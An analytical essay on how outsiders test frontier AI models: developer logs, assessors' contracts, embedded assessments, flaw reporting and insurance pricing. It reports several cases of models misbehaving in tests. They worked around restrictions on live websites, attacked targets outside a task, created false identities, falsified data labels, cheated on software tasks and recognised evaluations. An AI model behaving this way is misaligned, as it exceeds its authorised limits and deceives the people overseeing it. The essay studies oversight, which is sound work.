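Outsiders can test only the models that a company lets them use. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Earlier that year, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A model can do harm inside the company that built it, so Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use as well as products.

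Developers also have versions of their models without safeguards. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. It still placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Only the developer knows how closely a test resembles the model's training. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to explain which alignment tests it had built after training the model and how one of them related to that training. Without such information, an outsider can't rule out contamination.

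A developer's logs may be its most useful resource for testing. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new one. Another model simulated the tools. A monitor then checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

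Because the tasks were real, they looked less like a test. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, far below the 41.1% in Apollo's environments, though the tasks and settings differed too. The rate was still well above the 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI showed a judge model the original and Astra's version side by side, it picked Astra's as the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. An outsider without the logs would have to build such a test from public conversations.

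A developer with logs can still be slow to spot a problem in them. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

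A developer can change its conclusions because of incidents, even when outside tests support those conclusions. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own view of how much the models speed up AI research. The card also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

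### What developers' reports leave out

Charnock and colleagues warn that some developers publish results only with safeguards switched on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. Results without safeguards overstate what an ordinary customer can obtain. A reader needs both figures to see how much depends on the safeguards. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra, for example, cover only the model without its production filters.

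A report can also give results without connecting them to its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman made this complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), a review of reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For instance, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of its high-risk threshold, without explaining what score would have changed that conclusion. A model that beats experts on a written test may still be of little use in a laboratory, but nobody can check that argument until the company makes it.

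Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were not getting the best performance out of their models, and that they published too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered. An outside tester with access to the same model could find out by trying harder to get better results from it.

### What outsiders add

Outsiders bring tests that the developer didn't think of. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Its release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

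The AI Security Institute then wrote its own test, which appears in the Astra system card. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. In some cases it created false identities and tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

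Both results can be right, because OpenAI's zero applies only to the situations in its own test. In the institute's test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the institute's 12% is weak evidence about what it would do on a real network. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

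The LessWrong essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026) treats the institute's finding as strong evidence of misalignment. The finding does show a serious failure to follow the limits of a task. But OpenAI had claimed that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and the card gives no figure for Sol on the institute's test, so the finding can't show which model is better aligned.

Apollo compared Astra and Sol on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo could measure Astra's rate only because it ran the test so many times. With 100 runs, it would have had about a 16% chance of seeing at least one case.

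An outsider can also give the same test to models from different companies. Developers' reports mostly compare a company's new model with its older ones, on tests the company chose. Hurel and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years, and Apollo says it has worked with all the frontier laboratories.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August, under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the exercise.

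OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts. Its own o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but gave more wrong answers, so the ranking would depend on whether a test counted only wrong answers or only refusals. The Claude models were good at keeping to their system prompts when users tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

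Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter or agree with users too much. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had much reason to praise a competitor, which makes the favourable findings more believable. But each company knew its own models far better than the other's, and may have designed its tests around faults it had already seen in its own.

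All these models are now old. The exercise also covered only models already on the market, so neither company learned anything from it about the other's unreleased models.

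## Who chooses, pays for and publishes outside tests

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each company chose which of its own models the other could test. Most outside tests involve several such choices, and whoever makes them can change what the public learns without changing any results.

Suppose the airline hires an outside expert to attack the refund agent and makes every decision about the test, starting with which expert to hire. In Kaur's example, an expert faults 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones, so one clean report divides the odds that the agent is unsafe by nine. But the airline could hire experts one after another and mention only the first who finds nothing. With up to three experts, an unsafe agent gets a clean report 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³) and a safe one nearly always, so the report divides the odds by only 3.7. With up to ten experts,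 it divides them by 1.5.

A test's scope also affects its result. The agent described earlier wrongly paid 8.2% of dishonest claims overall, but only 2% of false excuses. If the airline limits the test to false excuses, even an honest and competent expert will report the lower figure. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by CDT, a digital rights group in Washington, gives a real example from New York City, which required audits of AI hiring tools in 2021. The audits seem to have covered too little to change what employers did.

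An expert who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

The airline may also want a month to repair any fault before the report comes out. That protects passengers, but if the report describes only the repaired agent, readers won't learn how often the old one failed. The airline may also remove anything it considers confidential. If that includes the number of runs and failures, readers will see the expert's opinion but won't be able to check it.

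### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI has published more about its terms for outside testing than most developers. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offers all assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, but some decline it. Payment never depends on the results.

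The agreement defines confidential information broadly, to include the assessor's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models, and the agreement's terms. Most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. An assessor who finds a fault in an unreleased model therefore needs OpenAI's written permission to tell anyone about it.

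METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's summary. The summary still reported that METR had caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers then approved which non-public information could go into the public one. In both cases, readers can't tell whether the companies held anything back.

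In September 2026 OpenAI said it wanted future assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a particular risk adequately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Assessors would check whether the evidence supported the argument and whether staff had followed its conditions. They would also test safeguards with grey-box access. Developers would have time to fix problems before the findings were published and could request redactions.

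A request is weaker than the right of approval in the 2025 contracts, at least on paper, but how much weaker depends on what happens when an assessor refuses.

### The agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". He did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Two months later the company announced four agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The tasks, as Mowshowitz quotes them and the assessors describe them, are:

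| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and records |
| Goodfire | Use models' internal activity to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, within which METR sets its own priorities |
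| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch faults such as deception | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |

METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms of an outside test. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

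Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The bigger restriction is that the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, though its staff will have access to at least one. Those findings go unredacted to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes.

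Apollo's terms are similar. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

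This right is very useful. If testers can write "OpenAI refused us these records, so we can't answer this question", readers won't assume that an omission means there was no problem, although the question remains unanswered.

Critics thought the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She objected that employees are the people who tell outsiders what they have missed. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded assessments yet, that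 it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope within three weeks. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The November announcement had offered Apollo "selected" models and training data, which fits both readings. One of Apollo's four questions was whether models had tried to undermine their developers during internal use, which records from part of one model's training could hardly settle.

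### The case for confidentiality and time to repair

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it is dangerous, and it may also put other companies' models at risk, because an attack on one model often works on similar ones. An assessor who reads training records learns things that competitors would pay for. OpenAI says it uses non-disclosure agreements so that it can share confidential material, and a developer that couldn't protect its secrets would probably give outsiders access only to the public endpoint.

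These reasons justify hiding the text of an attack or the details of a training method, but not the number of runs that failed. The airline's expert could report that the agent wrongly paid 12 of 500 dishonest claims without revealing how to get such a claim paid.

Delaying publication so the airline can fix the problem is also easier to defend when the delay has a fixed limit. A limit of, say, 60 days gives the airline a reason to hurry and prevents it from delaying the report by delaying the repair. A good report would give the failure rate before and after the fix.

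### Tests by governments

A government institute chooses its own staff and questions, and because taxpayers pay for its work, a developer can't threaten its income. But few institutes can compel a company to cooperate, so most depend on the developer for access to unreleased models.

Because anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the American institute needed no permission to assess them, and their Chinese developers had no say in what it published. But governments have interests too. A government that wants its own AI industry to prosper might look harder for faults in foreign models, and one that wants to use a weakness for espionage might not disclose it.

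The terms of government tests are harder to find than those of contracted ones. OpenAI mentions its work with the American and British institutes separately from its work with assessors, and the contract excerpts in the same post cover only the assessors. Unfavourable results can still become public, as when OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra included the British institute's finding that the model attacked targets outside its task.

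The US government is leaving much of this to the companies for now. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that the White House prefers the industry to police itself. An official told her that the leading companies had not yet agreed on what they wanted.

### Tests without permission

Anyone with an account can test a public product without asking permission. The tester picks the questions, pays for the test and decides when to publish. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, use "third-party" only for such research, done without a contract. They would call a contracted assessor a second party.

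The tester's main problem is the terms of service, which may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. A company that reads them broadly could treat an ordinary set of tests as a breach of contract. Anyone who tested the airline's refund agent uninvited would be in a worse position, because they would have to submit false claims for real money, and the airline might reasonably call that fraud.

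A company can also close a tester's account. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024), by Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, describes one case. Southen found that the image generator Midjourney produced near-copies of film stills, and Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results. Even the possibility of a ban can distort a test, because the tester may save the aggressive runs for last. If the airline's fraud monitor then blocks the tester after 200 of 500 planned runs, the missing runs will mostly be the aggressive ones.

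Longpre and Appel summarise proposals from *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors. Its central proposal is a safe harbour, under which a company would publish rules for researchers and promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken them. That promise wouldn't stop the company from suspending a researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), an earlier paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed protection against suspension as well as legal action.

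The other proposals deal with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Many companies offer only an email address for reporting one. The 2025 paper proposes a standard flaw report, which would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, the report should also state how often they occur for relevant prompts, which requires repeated runs like those described earlier. Researchers could submit reports anonymously, and companies would pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security ones.

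A new coordination centre would pass each report of a flaw to everyone affected. For example, someone who got an airline's AI refund agent to reveal a passport number might tell the airline without knowing that a dozen banks had built products on the same model.

In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but it chose the participants and made them sign non-disclosure agreements, so they were more like contractors than independent testers. In September 2026, it published a playbook for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Curi notes that this is voluntary. Neither step protects people who test a product without asking the company.

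The three arrangements compare roughly as follows:

| Decision | Contract with the developer | Government institute | No permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tester | The developer | The government | The tester |
| Who sets the scope | Both, but the developer controls access | The government, within the access it gets | The tester, within what the public product allows |
| Who pays | The developer, or the tester's own funders | Taxpayers | The tester or their funders |
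| Who gets time to fix faults | The developer, usually | Depends on the agreement | Nobody, unless the tester offers it |
| Who can withhold findings | The developer, in part | The government, and sometimes the developer | The tester, though the developer may threaten to sue |

Contracted testers can see the most and publish the least freely, while uninvited ones are free to publish but see only the finished product.

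### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent test may change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors at the centre collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk.

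The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of those 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company publicly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

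A company that fixed a fault quietly or without crediting the outsider still counts as not having responded, so the 86% is not the share of findings that companies ignored. The confidentiality terms described above make quiet repairs more likely. Companies may also have thought some of the findings were mistaken. The figure does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether their work had any effect. To find out, a tester has to run the same tests on the next version, which would cost little in the case of the airline's refund agent.

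### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new arrangement for two years, while the rest carried on as before.

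Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because a bad reading had become harder to hide.

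The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It also relied on conditions that AI testing mostly lacks. Particulates have a legal limit, a second technician can measure the same chimney, and a regulator could punish the factory. Deception by a language model has no comparable limit, and in many places no regulator would act on a breach. Gujarat's auditors were also more or less interchangeable. Choosing at random among Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce might assign a study of models' internal activity to people who specialise in something else.

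There is also no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results as those auditors did. Their incentives are different, since some take no money from developers. But an evaluator can depend on a developer for access as much as for fees. Transluce, for example, hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, which would require OpenAI's agreement.

Repeat measurements carry over best to AI testing. The airline could have a second tester regrade a random tenth of the first tester's transcripts and rerun some of the cases. If the first tester had passed wrong payments, the airline would see the two testers' results disagree.

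### The evaluators' own ties

Curi reports that in 2026 some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also pointed to links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. METR attracted the most attention because it had investigated the Hugging Face incident. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR.

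METR answered that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well placed to judge what its models can do.

Both sides have a point. If METR's dates are right, the investigator was not examining a company that their spouse helped to oversee. Refusing developers' money also removes the conflict that the Gujarat experiment addressed. But evaluators may still have friends at developers or hope to work there, and a shared conviction that AI is dangerous could affect how they read an ambiguous transcript. The alleged biases would work in opposite directions, since ties to a developer might make an evaluator lenient while ties to effective altruism might make one alarmist.

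Some ties are commercial. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned down the offer. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's protocols for the embedded assessments include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods.

The proposed replacements also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, sells evaluations of AI systems. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations don't measure how much a model's responses to prompts vary. The criticism is fair, but his company has a commercial interest in it. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and a strong incentive to find problems, but a company that won't let Transluce publish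 results about internal-only models is unlikely to show those models to a competitor.

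## Turning test results into risk estimates and decisions

Suppose an outside tester the airline trusts finds that the refund agent has an error rate of 0.5% in ordinary conversations and that 20% of hostile conversations end in an improper refund. To decide whether to leave the agent running, pay for a repair or buy insurance, the airline needs to know what the failures would cost in a year.

The airline expects a million conversations a year and thinks 0.2% of them will be hostile. Its accountants estimate that an ordinary error costs $30 on average and a successful attack $400. These figures are invented, but the calculation would be the same with real ones:

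| | 0.2% hostile | 1% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 998,000 | 990,000 |
| Errors (0.5%) | 4,990 | 4,950 |
| Cost at $30 each | $149,700 | $148,500 |
| Hostile conversations | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful attacks (20%) | 400 | 2,000 |
| Cost at $400 each | $160,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected loss | $309,700 | $948,500 |

If 1% of conversations are hostile instead of 0.2%, the expected loss triples, even though the test results are the same. The best repair also changes. At 0.2%, halving the ordinary error rate would save about $75,000 a year and halving the attackers' success rate would save $80,000, so the airline might as well pick the cheaper repair. At 1%, halving the attackers' success rate would save $400,000.

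A test battery can't supply the hostile share, because the tester chose how many attacks to include. The airline has to estimate the share from its fraud records, which miss unnoticed attacks. It has to get the cost of each failure from its accounts and lawyers.

The hostile share may also depend on the failure rate. If a fifth of attempts win $400, an attempt is worth $80 on average, and word will spread. Cutting the failure rate to 2% would reduce that to $8, so fewer people might try. The table doesn't include this benefit because it treats the number of attackers as fixed.

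The 20% has to be a rate per conversation, because the 2,000 is a count of conversations. If the tester had instead reported that attackers achieved 20% of goals within five attempts, and each attempt took one conversation, then 2,000 hostile conversations would cover only about 400 goals. The attackers would achieve about 80 of them and cost the airline $32,000 instead of $160,000.

The total also leaves out any outcome that the tests never produced. Garcia-Lorite and Merino define severity-weighted loss as a sum over observed outcomes, and they warn that rare ones may stay unobserved. If the agent made a mistake costing $200,000 in fines and legal fees once per million conversations, the expected loss would rise by nearly two thirds, but a tester with a few thousand runs would almost certainly never see the mistake.

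### Chance, uncertainty and shared faults

The airline won't get exactly 4,990 ordinary errors. If each conversation goes wrong independently with a probability of 0.5%, the standard deviation of the number of errors is:

√(998,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 70

Seventy errors cost about $2,100, which is small compared with a budget of $309,700. Chance affects losses from the attacks a little more because there are fewer of them and each costs more. Even so, the standard deviation of the year's total loss is only about $7,500.

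Not knowing the true rates matters far more. If the 0.5% came from five errors in 1,000 test runs, its 95% interval is roughly 0.16% to 1.16%, and the yearly cost of ordinary errors could be from $49,000 to $348,000. If the 20% came from 100 attacks, its interval is about 13% to 29%, which gives a yearly cost of $107,000 to $231,000. More testing narrows both intervals but doesn't improve the estimate of how many passengers are hostile.

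The independence assumption is also doubtful, because every conversation uses the same model, system prompt and tools. If the results of different conversations are correlated, the standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of the design effect described earlier. With 998,000 conversations, even a correlation of 0.001 raises the standard deviation from 70 errors to about 2,200. A correlation of that size would arise if the agent's underlying error rate typically moved by about 0.2 percentage points from one year to the next, perhaps because the developer updated the model.

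An insurer that covers many companies has the same problem on a larger scale. If it covers 100 airlines, each with a 1% chance of a disastrous year that costs $5 million, it should expect to pay $5 million a year. If the disasters are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is below one in ten million. But if all 100 airlines use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $500 million. The average cost is the same in both cases, and testing each airline's agent separately would also give the same failure rates.

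Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper from the time of GPT-4, raises this danger in connection with discrimination. If many companies use the same biased model on their customers, the insurer could face large class actions. The paper also describes "silent AI", meaning AI risks covered by ordinary policies that weren't priced to include them. For example, general liability insurance may cover an injury caused by an AI-controlled machine, and cyber insurance may cover an attack on a model. An insurer could therefore be heavily exposed to one model's failure without having sold any AI policies.

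Banks can create shared faults internally. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes platforms on which employees build their own agents, including one at the bank BNY that 20,000 employees use. If a shared template grants too many permissions, every agent built from it has the same fault. Separate reports on the agents might not mention this fault, and adding up the risks in those reports would not give the bank's overall risk.

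### How an insurer prices an agent

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, says it has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. One of its products protects a seller of AI that has guaranteed its customers a level of performance. Another protects a business against losses from AI that it uses itself, which is what the airline would want. The process in Munich Re's documents runs roughly as follows.

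The airline and the insurer begin by agreeing on what counts as bad performance. This is harder for a language model than for a fraud detector, because many tasks have no single correct output. Munich Re therefore wants the evaluation to cover one specified task, with clear limits on the topics and format of requests and a clear definition of a false or harmful answer. The refund agent suits this well, and the policy might set a threshold of 1% wrong decisions over a year, judged against the airline's written rules.

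The tests should then cover every kind of input, or at least a representative sample. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025), which is about the models that actuaries themselves use, suggests dividing the population into groups and sampling each in proportion to its size. It also recommends testing unusual cases, where a model may have had little data to learn from.

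To estimate the risk, the insurer's staff first examine how the developer built the model and how the company updates and monitors it, looking for things that could go wrong, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Then they use past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides by Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel, lists the data they review: stress tests, variation over time, and variation between subsets of cases.

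The slides also distinguish two ways a model that passed its tests can get worse in use, even if its weights stay the same. The inputs may change, as when a strike brings the airline many unusual claims. Or the right answer to the same input may change, as when a new law entitles passengers to refunds that the policy used to deny.

The premium depends on the quality of the model and the stability of its performance. Prosiegel describes the insured risk as errors above the expected number, so the airline would still bear the $149,700 it expects to lose on ordinary errors. With a threshold of 1%, the insurer would pay only after more than 9,980 errors. If the true rate stayed at 0.5% and errors were independent, that many errors would be about 71 standard deviations above the average, which won't happen. Almost all of the premium would therefore cover the possibility that the estimated rate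 is wrong or will change.

Suppose the insurer agrees to pay for errors above the threshold and thinks there is a 5% chance that the rate will rise to 2% for the year. If it does, the claim would be 9,980 errors at $30 each, or $299,400. The fair price before expenses and profit would be 5% of that, about $15,000. If the chance were 20%, it would be about $60,000. Tests run before launch give little information about this probability. Repeating them on different dates gives more, which may be why the slides list variation over time.

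The last step is to set the trigger for payment. In the white paper, the policy pays if damage occurs and the model has also missed its agreed threshold. If the agent made one disastrous payment but got 99.5% of its decisions right that year, it would have met the threshold, and the policy wouldn't pay. The airline would therefore be insured against a rise in common errors but not against a rare, expensive one. Munich Re says it can offer other triggers.

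The white paper also requires continuous monitoring when a product depends on another company's model. If that model gets significantly worse, or the insurer expects it to, the insurer may pause the policy, change the threshold or charge more. These terms protect the insurer from a fault that affects all its customers at once. But they shift some of that risk back to the customers, who may lose their cover just as the model starts to fail.

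### The cover sold with Mosaic

An insurance product from 2026 uses such thresholds. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, has joined with Munich Re to offer AI providers up to €15 million of cover for the performance guarantees they give customers. The policy pays if the system misses the guaranteed target. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave examples of possible guarantees: valuing a property to within 10% of its sale price, detecting 95% of defects in a factory, and catching at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

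Before it offers cover, the insurer needs past data comparing the model's predictions with what happened. For a house valuation model, eventual sale prices provide the comparison. For the refund agent, somebody has to check its decisions against the refund policy, and the grading errors described earlier could determine whether the insurer pays. If a model grader wrongly flags 0.5% of correct decisions, an agent with a true error rate of 0.6% would appear to exceed a 1% threshold.

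The Mosaic policy pays for missed performance targets, and the newspaper contrasts it with cover for cyberattacks and outages. An airline buying a similar policy would need to check whether a successful forgery counts as poor performance. If it doesn't, the policy would exclude more than half of the $309,700.

### Attacks as a measure of loss

Munich Re's white paper proposes using adversarial tests for one kind of cover, insurance against a model leaking private data. An insurer could simulate a large number of attacks, including prompt injections and attempts to reconstruct the training data, and measure how often they succeed. According to the paper, the insurer can use this success rate to estimate how frequently losses will occur.

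This is the clearest link between adversarial testing and insurance in Munich Re's documents. To estimate the risk, an insurer needs the success rate of simulated attacks, the number of real attacks per year and the cost of each leak. If 1% of simulated attacks succeed, a company that faces 100 such attacks a year should expect one leak, and a company that faces 10,000 should expect 100. The simulated attacks also have to resemble real ones, and paid testers may use quite different methods from thieves.

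Loss records could show whether insurers have got these numbers right, but the white paper acknowledges that loss data are limited. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that this type of cover already has claims experience, but gave no figures. To check the numbers, an outsider would need to know how many systems the insurers had covered, for how long, and how much they had paid out.

Court cases and settlements give some idea of what a failure can cost. Munich Re's FAQ mentions a tutoring company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a discrimination case over its hiring software. Such cases are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because nobody counts the systems that caused no lawsuit. They also tend to involve large losses, since small ones rarely reach a court.

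I wouldn't treat a low premium as evidence that an agent is safe. Even if an insurer had covered 50 similar systems for a year without a claim, the yearly chance of a claim per system could be almost 6%. The insurance experience since 2018 also includes older models, such as fraud detectors, and may be a poor guide to the risks of agents that talk to the public and move money.

### The December 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

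Developers instead have to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions. The cost of a serious cyberattack can't be estimated reliably, so OpenAI uses thresholds. A model rated Critical for cybersecurity needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI first gave a model this rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026.

Under OpenAI's rules, either of two abilities is enough for the rating:

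- The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems that matter to society, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had earlier rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, and had said it could not rule out Critical for Astra. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened web browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Most of this evidence concerns the first ability.

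The AI Security Institute's test concerns the second. Its staff built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With a planted weakness, the institute would have learned only whether a model could find what a person had hidden. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had gone through a security design review.

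Each model's results were almost perfectly consistent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. In April, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a much easier simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

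GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% lower bound of 78% on its success rate. Twelve runs is a fairly small number, but it is plenty to show that the model can reliably break into this network. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs used the same one and so provide a sample of only one company network.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one:

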